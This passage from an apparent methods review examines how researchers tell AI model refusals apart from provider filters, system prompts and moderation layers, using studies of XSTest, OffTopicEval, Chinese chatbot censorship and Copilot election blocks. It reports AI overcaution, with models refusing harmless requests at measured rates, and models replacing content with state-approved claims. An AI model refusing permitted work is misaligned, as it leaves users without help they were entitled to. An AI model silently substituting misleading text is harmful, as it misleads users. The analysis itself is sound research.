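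Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased. That seems right, but all 400 requests came after the rise. A hundred runs from August would have allowed a much better comparison. One full round with GPT-4.1 cost about $55, so a hundred would cost about $5,500. It would be cheaper to choose a few dozen borderline pages in advance and repeat only those in every round.

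Testing the layers separately helps narrow down the cause of a change. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the public endpoint showed no such increase, so the endpoint can't explain the rise. Remaining explanations include an update to GPT-4.1, a hidden instruction, and chance. Chance is a serious possibility with only about ten pages.

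The study notes that the Israel result coincided with news about the war in Gaza, and the abortion result with a Texas bill on abortion pills. It presents a link to these events as speculation, and the timing is weak evidence for one. With 52 categories followed across several models, some category will often jump by chance, and a news story from the same week is easy to find.

### When the model blames the length

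GPT-4.1 often responded that a page was too long to repeat. From August 15, Dai and colleagues cut such pages to their first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. This experiment also changes only one thing, the length of the request. Some of the shortened pages got through, but GPT-4.1 refused others again, still giving length as the reason.

Length is therefore part of the explanation but probably not all of it. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on the grounds that the passage was long and "sensitive". The page is longer than about 97% of the pages, but GPT-4.1 repeated a longer one in more than 380 cases. Sending an uncontroversial page of exactly the same length many times would help to separate the two reasons.

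The length refusals make up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, GPT-4.1's rate falls from 3.9% to about 1.2% and GPT-5's from 1.2% to about 1.1%, so the difference between the models almost disappears. On these pages, the main change may be that GPT-5 refuses less often to repeat long texts, though the study treats its lower rate as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less.

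The same problem affects conclusions about topics. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about US political figures, with Joe Biden first and Donald Trump second. Wikipedia's articles about presidents are very long, so these refusals may reflect page length rather than just caution about politics.

GPT-5 gave other reasons, citing potentially defamatory allegations on the page "Weinstein effect" and recent claims it couldn't verify on "Tech bro". GPT models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying with attribution. The models repeated many similar pages without objecting, so Dai and colleagues don't assume that the stated reasons are the real ones.

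The rates also exclude replies that fail the task without openly declining. GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version with parts removed. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with text calling the island an "inalienable part of China". If a company trains a new model to redirect users more often instead of refusing, the measured refusal rate will fall even if users get no more of what they asked for.

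### The same model with and without a system prompt

System prompts are easier to test than filters because anyone who runs a model can add or remove a system prompt. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of such a test. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are safe but sound unsafe, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke.

In one study, researchers tested Meta's Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, and Mistral 7B with and without a "guardrail" prompt that told it to be more careful. They set the temperature to zero to reduce randomness.

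| Model | System prompt | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Original | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 | None | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Guardrail | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals of safe requests from 38% to 14%. Someone who had only the conversations, without the system prompt, could easily have attributed all of the original refusals to the model's training.

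The prompt's effect on Llama 2 depended on the type of question. Removing the prompt cut full refusals of definition questions, such as "What is LSD?", from 40% to 4%, so most of those refusals came from the prompt. For questions with an obviously safe context, such as building a weapon in Minecraft, full refusals fell only from 96% to 60%, so most of those came from the model's training.

The effect also depends on the model. On unsafe requests, the guardrail prompt raised Mistral's full refusals by 64 points. Llama 2's original prompt raised Llama 2's full refusals by only 2 points, since the model already refused nearly everything. The two prompts differed, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models, but it shows that researchers can't measure a prompt's effect on one model and subtract it from another's results.

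*AOR-Bench* (2026) found similar effects in models that take audio input. It tested them on harmless requests that seem harmful, using three system prompts that stressed helpfulness, scrutiny or safety. The safety prompt generally raised refusals a lot and the helpfulness prompt tended to lower them, while the effect of the scrutiny prompt varied by model. Refusals by one model, MiMo-Audio, changed relatively little under any of the three.

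System prompts can also change how often a model declines for lack of knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer questions that have no good answer. A system prompt that described when not to respond made them decline more often, with little effect on the questions they should answer. A reply like "I don't have enough information" may therefore be partly due to the system prompt.

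Researchers can measure a prompt's effect before the model has written a full reply. At each step, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives a model the same question with and without an extreme safety prompt and compares these probabilities, especially for tokens that tend to start a refusal, such as "I". It then uses the difference to make refusals more or less likely.

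The same comparison could show researchers effects that don't appear in the final text. If the prompt raises the probability of a refusal from 5% to 40%, the model might still answer on a single try both with and without the prompt. Detecting the change this way requires access to the token probabilities, which is easiest with a model that researchers run themselves.

### When the system prompt makes no difference

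If refusals stay the same whatever the system prompt says, the cause may be a filter. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *RefusalBench*, a study of requests about biological research. They tested five models on 36 of the study's prompts under four alternative system prompts. The refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. Those of the other three models, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

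Weidener and colleagues say this contrast fits their view that the Claude refusals come from Anthropic's API system, not the model's weights. That is plausible, because a classifier that looks for dangerous biology could stop a request whether the system prompt describes a helpful research assistant or a cautious one.

But a strongly trained model could produce the same pattern. Llama 2's full refusals of unsafe requests changed by only two points in XSTest, and anyone can download that model and run it without a provider's filter. A ceiling effect could also produce the pattern, because a model that already refuses 95% of requests can't refuse many more, although a permissive prompt could still lower the rate.

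The stop reason would be better evidence. Weidener and colleagues used Anthropic's own API for the Claude models, so counting responses with the stop reason "refusal" under each system prompt would show how many of the steady refusals came from the classifier.

### How published system prompts help

Röttger and colleagues could test Llama 2's original prompt because Meta had released both the prompt and the model. After they criticised the model's excessive refusals in an early draft, and others raised similar complaints, Meta removed the prompt.

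Before running an experiment, a researcher can read a published prompt to see whether it mentions the topic. If the prompt bans election questions and the model declines one, the ban is the obvious first explanation. To test it, the researcher can delete the sentence containing the ban, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged and send the question again several times. If the refusals stop, the sentence caused them, but if they continue, the model would probably have refused anyway.

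Publication also helps people who reuse experimental data. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measured how chatbots influence people's views on policy. Its control group talked about travel with a chatbot whose system prompt included the sentence "Do not discuss other topics." Participants had just answered questions about policy, and some might have raised those issues in the chat.

The researchers had told the chatbot to steer the conversation back to holidays if a participant asked about immigration, because a policy discussion would have spoiled the control group. Someone who saw only the conversation could take this as evidence that the model avoids politics. The researchers published the prompt, so anyone who reuses the conversations can avoid this mistake.

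A published prompt is useful only if it was the one in use. A company might change the prompt on its website before updating the public copy, or give some users extra instructions. Website prompts don't normally apply to requests through an API. Researchers should save the prompt with its date and check that it belongs to the access route they are studying.

### What obeying a prompt shows about the model

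When a model refuses because its system prompt told it to, the refusal still shows that the model obeyed the prompt, and models differ a great deal in how much they do so.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each model into 21 specialised assistants, including one for medical scheduling. Each prompt listed what the assistant could discuss and what it had to decline. They then asked the assistants off-topic factual multiple-choice questions from a standard exam for language models, which a general-purpose chatbot would normally try to answer.

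| Model | Off-topic questions declined | Disguised off-topic questions declined | On-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 99.9% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.3% | 28.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 69.7% | 4.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 25.5% | 1.6% | 99.5% |

These figures are for English. In the disguised version, another model rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's job.

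Ranking the models by their pooled refusals would mainly measure how well they follow an instruction to stay on topic, because the off-topic questions were harmless. It would show almost nothing about what the models would refuse without that instruction. Mistral would rank as the most restrictive model here and the smaller Llama as the most open. Mistral also declined about 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer, so part of its high refusal rate may come from declining too readily.

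The prompts in this test also supplied a standard reply for off-topic questions. If a model copies that reply word for word, its output looks exactly like a filter's canned message, and the repetition rule from the previous section would misclassify it as a filter message.

Obeying a specific instruction reveals less about a model's training than obeying a vague one. If an operator writes "decline all questions about elections" in the prompt, the operator has made the decision and the model only has to recognise the topic. A model told only to be careful and avoid harm has to decide what counts as harmful, and those decisions come largely from its training.

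In XSTest, Mistral 7B with its guardrail prompt refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but complied with nearly identical requests about trans and disabled people. The prompt made the model refuse more often overall, but the inconsistency between groups probably came from the model.

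## Comparing web pages, APIs and locally run models

Outsiders can't turn off the filter on a commercial chatbot, but they can read the traffic between the website and their browser. They can often also reach the same model another way, such as through an API or, if the company has released the weights, by running it on their own computers. If a question reliably gets an answer through one route and reliably gets none through another, and both routes run the same version of the model, the cause is probably something other than the weights.

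### Reading the traffic between server and browser

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They worked with three experts on information controls in China to write 80 questions on topics that the Chinese government may consider sensitive, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they sent all 240 versions to each service five times, with web search turned on, for a total of 1,200 requests per service.

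A program typed the questions into the websites and saved what appeared on the screen, while the researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic. All five services send an answer in small pieces, so the traffic contains the text that reached the browser even if the page later removed it.

When Qwen was asked who the leader of China is, the browser received a complete answer naming Xi Jinping. The page instead showed a message about a connection problem, with the words "Content security warning: output text data may contain inappropriate content!", so a log of the screen would contain only that message.

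The traffic also shows how far a request got before the block:

1. **Input.** The service stops before it searches or answers. Qwen rejects the request with status 400 and an error that gives the stage as "input". DeepSeek and Kimi return status 200 and then send a content filter message where the answer should be.
2. **Before the search results.** Baidu-Chat announces what it will search for, then ends the stream without sending any results.
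3. **After the search results.** With DeepSeek and Kimi, the results reach the browser and a content filter error follows. Baidu-Chat sends a refusal sentence all at once, not in pieces like a normal answer.
4. **Output.** Part or all of an answer arrives before the block. Qwen's error gives the stage as "output", and DeepSeek's finish reason is "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop".

Blocks at the two search stages are best grouped with input blocks, because they occur before the model starts to answer. But the search results, rather than the user's question, may have triggered them.

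Many of these blocks look alike on the screen. DeepSeek's page shows no warning when the filter stops a question, so a user can't tell an input block from an output block or a model refusal.

Moderation blocks on Doubao and Baidu-Chat are harder to identify, even in the traffic, because neither platform sends an explicit error. Doubao sends the sentence "Sorry, I can't answer your question" and a pop-up that suggests another topic. In an output block, this sentence directly follows the unfinished answer in the same reply, so someone reading only the text would think the model had started to answer and then refused.

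Baidu-Chat sends the whole answer, but the page displays only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. Ablove and colleagues ruled out a slow browser because particular questions kept producing the same result. Their inference is reasonable, but a repeated result is weaker evidence than an error that identifies the stage at which the block occurred, so the figures for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen are more reliable than the 396 output blocks the study attributes to Baidu-Chat.

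### Input blocks repeat and output blocks vary

The filters stopped 186 of the 240 questions at least once on Baidu-Chat, 117 on Kimi, 88 on DeepSeek, 62 on Qwen and 14 on Doubao. How often they stopped the same question depended mainly on the stage. The averages below are calculated from the study's counts, which treat each language version as a separate question.

| Stage | Service | Questions | Blocks | Average blocks in five runs |
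|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Qwen | 33 | 165 | 5.0 |
| Before search results | Baidu-Chat | 10 | 38 | 3.8 |
| After search results | Kimi | 30 | 121 | 4.0 |
| After search results | Baidu-Chat | 28 | 69 | 2.5 |
| Output | Kimi | 82 | 203 | 2.5 |
| Output | DeepSeek | 70 | 143 | 2.0 |

The study's text calls the 143 DeepSeek blocks input blocks, but they are almost certainly output blocks. They make up 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, the share the study gives for output blocks. Also, DeepSeek's input filter stopped the same questions in all five runs, so 70 questions would have produced 350 input blocks.

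Kimi's and Doubao's input filters were just as consistent, and Baidu-Chat had only one input block. By contrast, only 29 of 349 output-blocked questions met an output block in all five runs. (The breakdown by service adds up to 32, but the share is below 10% either way.)

The difference makes sense because an input filter checks the same question each time, while an output filter checks a newly written answer that may or may not contain a sensitive phrase. But almost any correct answer about China's leader, for example, contains Xi Jinping's name, and DeepSeek's output filter blocked the answer to that question in at least four of five runs in every language.

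Repeating a question can help researchers identify why it failed. If it fails once and succeeds four times, a fixed input filter is an unlikely cause. But repetition can't distinguish an output filter from a model that sometimes refuses. In the study, questions that produced a model refusal did so in three of five runs on average. Input filters can also be inconsistent, as Moonshot's API filter was in the Wikipedia guessing game.

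Filtering also varies by language. The input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao stopped exactly the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter stopped two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but both usually got a full answer in Chinese. A researcher who tested only in English could conclude that the Qwen model avoids the subject, even though the filter stopped those questions before the model could answer.

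### What a withdrawn answer shows

When the browser receives an answer that the page then removes, the model has complied and the platform has blocked the answer. These removed answers are some of the best evidence an outsider can get about a model behind a filter. DeepSeek's and Qwen's were nearly as long as their normal answers on average, so the filter usually acted late. Kimi's were shorter, so it is less certain how they would have ended.

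On DeepSeek's website, filters blocked 230 of 1,200 requests, and the model itself refused another 36. A log of the screen would show all 266 as unanswered, but the model wrote the refusal in only 14% of them. In 54%, the filter stopped the model while it was answering. The remaining requests were blocked before the model produced any answer. It might have refused some of them, so 36 is the minimum number of requests it would have refused.

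A withdrawn answer may not be frank, since the model could be repeating the government's position when a name in the text triggers the filter. Even without a block, Qwen's answers on one topic varied a great deal. Asked five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang lost his post as foreign minister, it once called the change a normal rotation of officials and four times cited the official dismissal and reports of an affair. Researchers therefore need to read the withdrawn text before drawing conclusions about a model's politics, and they can do so in the raw streams that Ablove and colleagues have published.

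The traffic also doesn't show what happened on the server before the response was sent. If a second model rewrote a blocked answer before the server sent any of it, as in the system that Hu and colleagues tested, the replacement would look like ordinary model text.

That doubt applies to DeepSeek's 36 refusals, which all had the same wording. But the downloadable R1 model gives the same "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" reply with no website involved. This makes a model refusal the more likely explanation, though it isn't proof, because the website ran a different model, V3.

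Search can also change the result. Excluding requests blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88.3% of requests when it skipped the search and 22.4% when it completed one. After a completed search, the output filter stopped 73.5% of requests. DeepSeek triggered searches automatically and may have done so more often for sensitive questions, so search didn't necessarily cause the whole gap. But search results can introduce sensitive text into an answer, so a comparison between this website and an API is fairer if search is on for both or off for both.

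A smaller test in February 2025 used public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao behaved consistently across all three. The study doesn't report a test from mainland China, where the services might apply different rules.

### One hundred statements by web page and API

In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 the same 100 sensitive statements, once on the web page and once through the API (*Dual Standards*, 2026). The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and a mixed group that included crime and drugs. Judges read each pair of answers and decided which was more moderated. Moderation included warnings and evasive answers as well as refusals.

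| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |
| Two human annotators | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The GPT-4o figures come from comparing pairs of answers, so 18% means that GPT-4o rated the web answer as the more moderated of the two for 18 of 100 statements. For most of the rest, it rated the two answers as equally moderated. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes these figures as the share of responses moderated on each route.

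All three judges lean the same way, but GPT-4o's margins are small. If neither route were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 nearly half the time. Claude's margins are far too large to be explained by chance, but Claude and the human annotators gave the same verdict on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

The judge models agreed only weakly with the humans about moderation, with kappas from 0.04 to 0.24. The human verdicts aren't a firm standard either, because two of the study's authors reached them together, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree independently.

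A separate classifier, which rated each answer by itself, labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, it labelled fewer answers as moderated on the web (78%) than through the API (89%). The study's conclusion that web pages are consistently stricter is therefore too strong. Its evidence suggests a difference of unknown size for ChatGPT and a weaker one for Gemini.

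The study also lacks a baseline. Sending every statement to the API twice and judging those pairs the same way would show how many "stricter" verdicts come from chance.

Even a firm difference wouldn't reveal its cause. The web page and the API can differ in several ways at once:

- The web page may run extra filters.
- The company can put its own hidden system prompt before the conversation on the web page.
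- The two routes may use different sampling settings or tools, such as search.
- The web page may send some messages to another model, as ChatGPT does.

The study gave the model the same instruction in the API and on the web page, telling it that it was an expert at responding to statements. This instruction was the system prompt in the API but part of the user's message on the web page, where it would have followed any prompt from Google or OpenAI. The researchers could not read or remove such a prompt.

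In one of the study's examples, Gemini was asked about depictions of the prophet. It gave detailed history through the API and added prominent content warnings on the web page. The warnings could have come from a hidden instruction to treat religion with care or from a second model that edits answers, but not from a filter that only withholds text.

Answer lengths also suggest that a filter wasn't the only difference. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the web page and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. *Dual Standards* concludes that the web page and the API probably use different generation settings. The difference in length may also have affected the judging, since a longer answer has more room for disclaimers.

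A follow-up could record the web page's traffic, as Ablove and colleagues did, and save the API's stop reasons. A withdrawn answer would point to a filter. If the traffic contained only a complete, cautious answer, a hidden prompt would become more likely, though not certain.

### DeepSeek without the website

DeepSeek's website visibly removes answers, but evidence from the released weights shows that the downloaded model is censored too.

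*R1dacted* is the clearest source. In addition to its main set of about 10,030 prompts, it tested R1 with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate, for the Great Leap Forward, was 67%. The main set can't provide a censorship rate because it includes only prompts that R1 censored and that GPT-4o, o3-mini and a Llama model all did not flag as unsafe.

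R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored replies the reasoning section was empty and was followed by a refusal or a standard positive statement about China. An empty reasoning section in an API log isn't evidence of a filter, even though it looks much as if one had swapped in a prepared text, because the released weights also produce replies in this form.

The researchers also asked R1 to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects and saw no censorship. A simple keyword filter would have reacted to the names in the articles. The result fits training better than a filter, because a model that has learned to deflect direct questions could easily fail to do so when asked to translate.

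However, DeepSeek's models differ greatly from one another. The researchers sent the main prompt set to V3 through Azure, where 12.9% of the replies were standard positive statements and 0.5% were refusals. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's output, and these censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. Someone who compared DeepSeek's website with one of these smaller models run at home would be comparing two different models, and would wrongly conclude that the website caused all of the censorship.

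For another Chinese model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the website does seem to be responsible for most of the censorship. The model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when run locally, but its official web chat was much stricter. *R1dacted* gives no refusal rate for the web chat.

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-matched comparison. As part of a study of 15 models in 13 languages, the researchers tested the same version of DeepSeek V3 through DeepSeek's API and on their own servers. They define hard moderation as a complete refusal or an empty reply, while soft moderation includes evasion, heavy disclaimers, partial answers and false information.

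| DeepSeek V3 | Hard moderation | Soft moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API | 3.5% | 26.8% |
| On the researchers' servers | 4.0% | 23.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about which version had more soft moderation. Its abstract and conclusion say the local version did, while the detailed results and a chart show more through the API. The detailed results are more credible because a separate breakdown matches them. On statements about religion written for China, the moderation rate was 41.4% through the API and about 24% on the researchers' servers.

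In either case, most of the soft moderation remained when the model ran outside DeepSeek's service. In the same study, the three Chinese models run locally moderated the statements about China 36% of the time, compared with 22% for the other local models. Since all of these models ran locally, a provider's filter can't explain the difference.

Soft moderation covers more than political censorship, though. The study's statements include hate speech and questions about bombs, and its classifier counts a reply as moderated if the model politely disagrees with a hateful remark. The 23.2% therefore includes many answers that have nothing to do with China's rules. The religion figures are more relevant, but the extra moderation through the API could still come from a filter, a hidden prompt or different sampling settings.

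### Speed and location as clues

Response times might help detect filters. In the same study, moderated replies had a median response time of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds for the others. The researchers suggest that a filter may stop the model before it writes a full answer.

But moderated replies were also shorter, with a median of 398 characters compared with 906. Dividing median length by median response time gives roughly 120 characters per second for moderated replies and 150 for the rest. A short refusal takes less time to write than a long answer, so a shorter response time alone doesn't point to a filter. A better test would compare replies of equal length from the same model, or measure the time before the first word.

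Location could be more informative, because a request's origin is available to a service but not to model weights alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the statements about German politics more than 50% of the time for requests from India and about 29% of the time for requests from Brazil. Adding a location to the prompt of a local Qwen model didn't significantly change its moderation rate.

This is only weak evidence for a rule on Google's side. Up to half of the statements in each group were selected at random, so the two countries may not have received the same ones. Sending identical statements from both countries many times would show whether the difference is real.

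### Errors and missing topics in DeepSeek's API

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a study of DeepSeek's API, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) counted errors separately from what the model wrote. In February and March 2025, they asked R1 to comment on 646 topics, almost all in Chinese, from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored.

The API blocked four prompts with the error "Content Exists Risk" and returned empty replies to eight more. In another 72 cases, R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but the final answer contained none of its key terms. None of these problems occurred in tests of 20 topics unrelated to China.

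Counting only errors would have given a rate of 0.6%, and counting empty replies as well would have given 1.9%. Most of the omissions were in answers that arrived normally. But matching key terms is a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words.

The cause of the omissions in those 72 answers is also uncertain. The model may have learned to drop the topic, or a hidden step between the reasoning and the answer may have removed it. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't say whether such a step exists. Running the same 72 prompts on the released weights would test this directly. If the topics still disappeared, a hidden step would not be needed to explain the omissions.

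The table below collects the results for DeepSeek by access route.

| Access route | Model and study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | V3, Ablove and colleagues | Filters stopped 88 of 240 questions at least once; the model refused 36 of 1,200 requests |
| DeepSeek's API | R1, Qiu and colleagues | 4 errors, 8 empty replies and 72 answers without the topic, for 646 prompts |
| DeepSeek's API | V3, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* | 3.5% hard and 26.8% soft moderation |
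| Azure | V3, *R1dacted* | 0.5% refusals and 12.9% standard statements, on prompts that R1 censored |
| Local | V3, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* | 4.0% hard and 23.2% soft moderation |
| Released weights | R1, *R1dacted* | Every question censored on 66 of 96 topics |

These numbers can't reliably rank the routes, because the studies define censorship differently and use different prompts. The reported censorship rate for R1 is far higher on a private computer than through DeepSeek's own API, but *R1dacted* counts a standard positive statement about China as censorship. Qiu and colleagues would not count the same statement if it repeated a key term from the prompt. AI Watchman's much higher rate of error codes in Chinese came from whole Wikipedia pages, which give a filter far more text to react to than a short topic does. Only the two rows from *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* compare one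 model by two routes on similar material.

### Election questions on Copilot and Gemini

In 2024, Stanusch and colleagues measured active moderation (a layer on top of the model) in the web versions of Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT, but not passive moderation (fine-tuning). They had no API or local comparison, so they distinguished the two by the fixed wording of the replies and by Copilot's page code.

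The Copilot test used 50 questions about the European Parliament election and 50 about the US presidential election, each asked twice in ten languages, for a total of 2,000 requests. In English, Copilot blocked 93% of the European questions and 96% of the American ones. The block rate fell to 23% for the European questions in Greek and to 20% for the American questions in German.

The researchers also changed single terms in otherwise identical prompts. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 71.8% of prompts with terms from the European election and 91% of those with American terms. In Dutch, the figures were 39% and 74%.

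We would expect these gaps if the operator had tuned a filter mainly on English and on American politics. They don't prove that a filter was responsible, since a model can also learn caution better in one language than in another. The identical notice and the evidence in Copilot's page code are stronger reasons to call these moderation blocks.

In a smaller manual test, Gemini answered only 2% of the election prompts, while ChatGPT answered most of them. The researchers believe Gemini's fixed notice came from a separate layer. If so, the 2% reflects Google's policy for its website and doesn't show that its model was far more reluctant than OpenAI's to answer election questions. Sending the same questions through the Gemini API would have shown whether the model also declined.

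Three months later the researchers repeated 50 of the European questions by hand in four languages. Copilot's rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They found the change by chance, and Microsoft had given little explanation of it. A study comparing Copilot before and after the change could have mistaken it for a change in the model.

The division into active and passive moderation leaves out system prompts. A company can use one to tell its model to answer every election question with a fixed sentence, which requires neither a separate moderation layer nor fine-tuning. The page code makes this explanation less likely for Copilot. The audit reports no such code for Gemini, so a system-prompt constraint remains possible there.

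### Chinese models through APIs

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu used APIs, which they list as a limitation because the websites may behave differently. They counted a reply as a refusal if it had fewer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". They also counted missing replies as refusals. Missing replies were rare, but the main article doesn't report API errors separately.

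The 36% for DeepSeek is a pooled refusal rate. Most of these refusals were probably text replies, because missing replies were rare. Some of that text could be canned messages from the API, and some could reflect a genuine lack of knowledge.

This matters little for the study's main question, which is whether models from China withhold more political information and whether government rules may be a reason. A company can comply with those rules through training or through a filter, and both would count. The figures are less suitable for ranking the models' own tendency to refuse. For example, ChatGLM's low rate may reflect milder training, a weaker filter or both, because the version in the study came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023.

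Some censorship does not appear in API logs. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that certain prompts made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and then erase the whole conversation from the chat history. A dataset of saved Ernie Bot chats would lack these conversations, so its refusal rate would be too low on the most sensitive subjects.

They also describe a refusal that nobody has traced to its source. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. A researcher could investigate by asking the question several times on the website while recording the traffic, and several times with the released weights of the same version running locally. An answer that reached the browser and then disappeared from the page would point to an output filter. If the local model also declined, training alone could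 explain the refusal.

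## How blocked requests change benchmark scores

Suppose a study sends a chatbot 10,000 requests. A filter blocks 300 of them before the model answers, and the model declines 200 of the other 9,700. The study could report a refusal rate of 5.0% if it counts the blocks as refusals, or 2.06% if it excludes the blocked requests.

Call the number of requests *N*, the number of input blocks *B*, and the number of remaining requests that the model declines *D*. The log gives two rates directly:

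pooled refusal rate = (*B* + *D*) / *N* = 500 / 10,000 = 5.0%

refusal rate on requests the model saw = *D* / (*N* − *B*) = 200 / 9,700 = 2.06%

Neither is the rate *R* that the model would have shown on all 10,000 requests without a filter. It might have answered all 300 blocked requests or declined all of them, so *R* lies in a range:

*D* / *N* ≤ *R* ≤ (*B* + *D*) / *N*

The range here is 2.0% to 5.0%. The 2.06% figure probably underestimates *R*, because filters tend to block the kind of request that models decline. If the model would have declined 60% of the blocked requests, *R* would be (200 + 180) / 10,000, or 3.8%.

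A change to the filter can move the first two rates in opposite directions. If the provider tightens the filter so that it blocks another 300 requests, 90 of which the model used to decline, the pooled rate rises to 7.1%, while the rate on requests that reached the model falls to 110 / 9,400, or 1.17%. A study using the pooled rate could report that the model had become stricter, and one using the second rate could report that it had become more permissive, although the model is the same.

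### Blocks and refusals for Claude Opus 5

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six models. Jordan used stop reasons and error codes to tell blocks from refusals that the models wrote. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless.

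The last three columns below apply the formulas to Jordan's figures. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that look toxic, and HarmBench contains harmful ones.

| Prompts | Blocked | Refused by Opus 5 | Pooled rate | Rate on prompts that passed | Range for *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,664 | 10.4% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 11.5% | 10.3% to 20.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 17.4% | 6.2% | 23.6% | 7.5% | 6.2% to 23.6% |
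| HarmBench | 34.6% | 59.7% | 94.3% | 91.3% | 59.7% to 94.3% |

Opus 5 ranks as the third most restrictive of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard when measured by the pooled rate. It would still rank third if every block Jordan recorded for the other five models had occurred on this benchmark. But Opus 5 itself refused a smaller share of the prompts than any of the others.

On HarmBench, blocked requests can make Opus 5 look more compliant than it was. It wrote refusals to 59.7% of the prompts, the lowest figure of the six models, but the filter stopped most of the other 40%. The model declined about nine in ten of the prompts that got through. A refusal rate that doesn't count blocks as refusals makes sense only if it also leaves the blocked prompts out of the denominator.

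Jordan writes that half of Opus 5's refusals "never reached the model at all". That is too strong, because Jordan also says the classifier stops requests before or during generation, and a request stopped during generation has already reached the model.

### When the filter stops an answer

Output blocks need a separate count because the model was usually complying. Suppose that in the first example a filter also withholds 400 answers that the model had started or finished. Users now get no answer to 900 of the 10,000 requests, a pooled rate of 9.0%, but the model declined only 200 of the 9,700 requests it received. A study that reports 900 model refusals counts those 400 withheld answers as refusals.

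These 400 requests therefore stay in the denominator, *N* − *B*, but are not counted in *D*. The exception is any request whose withheld text was a refusal or was turning into one, which a researcher can check only if the log keeps the fragment. If the log doesn't keep the fragments, the upper bound on *R* also has to include the output blocks.

In the previous section's counts from DeepSeek's website, filters stopped 87 of 1,200 requests before the model wrote anything and 143 afterwards, and the model refused 36. The pooled rate, which counts all three groups as refusals, is 22.2%, but the model refused only 3.2% of the requests that reached it. If the 143 withdrawn answers count as compliance, *R* lies between 3.0% and 10.3%.

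Platform moderation blocks and model refusals are harder to tell apart when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Claude Fable 5.1 in two harnesses, the programs that give an agent its tools and instructions. On SpatialBench-Verified, a biology benchmark, the refusal rate was 49.3% in the harness Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 instead had more refusals in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An agent's refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

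On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, which LatchBio takes as a sign of the input classifier. On the other benchmarks, most came later. A late refusal could be an output block, but it could also come from the input classifier, because an agent sends a new request after each step and a file it has just opened could trigger the classifier halfway through a task.

### Fable 5.1 on EnigmaForge

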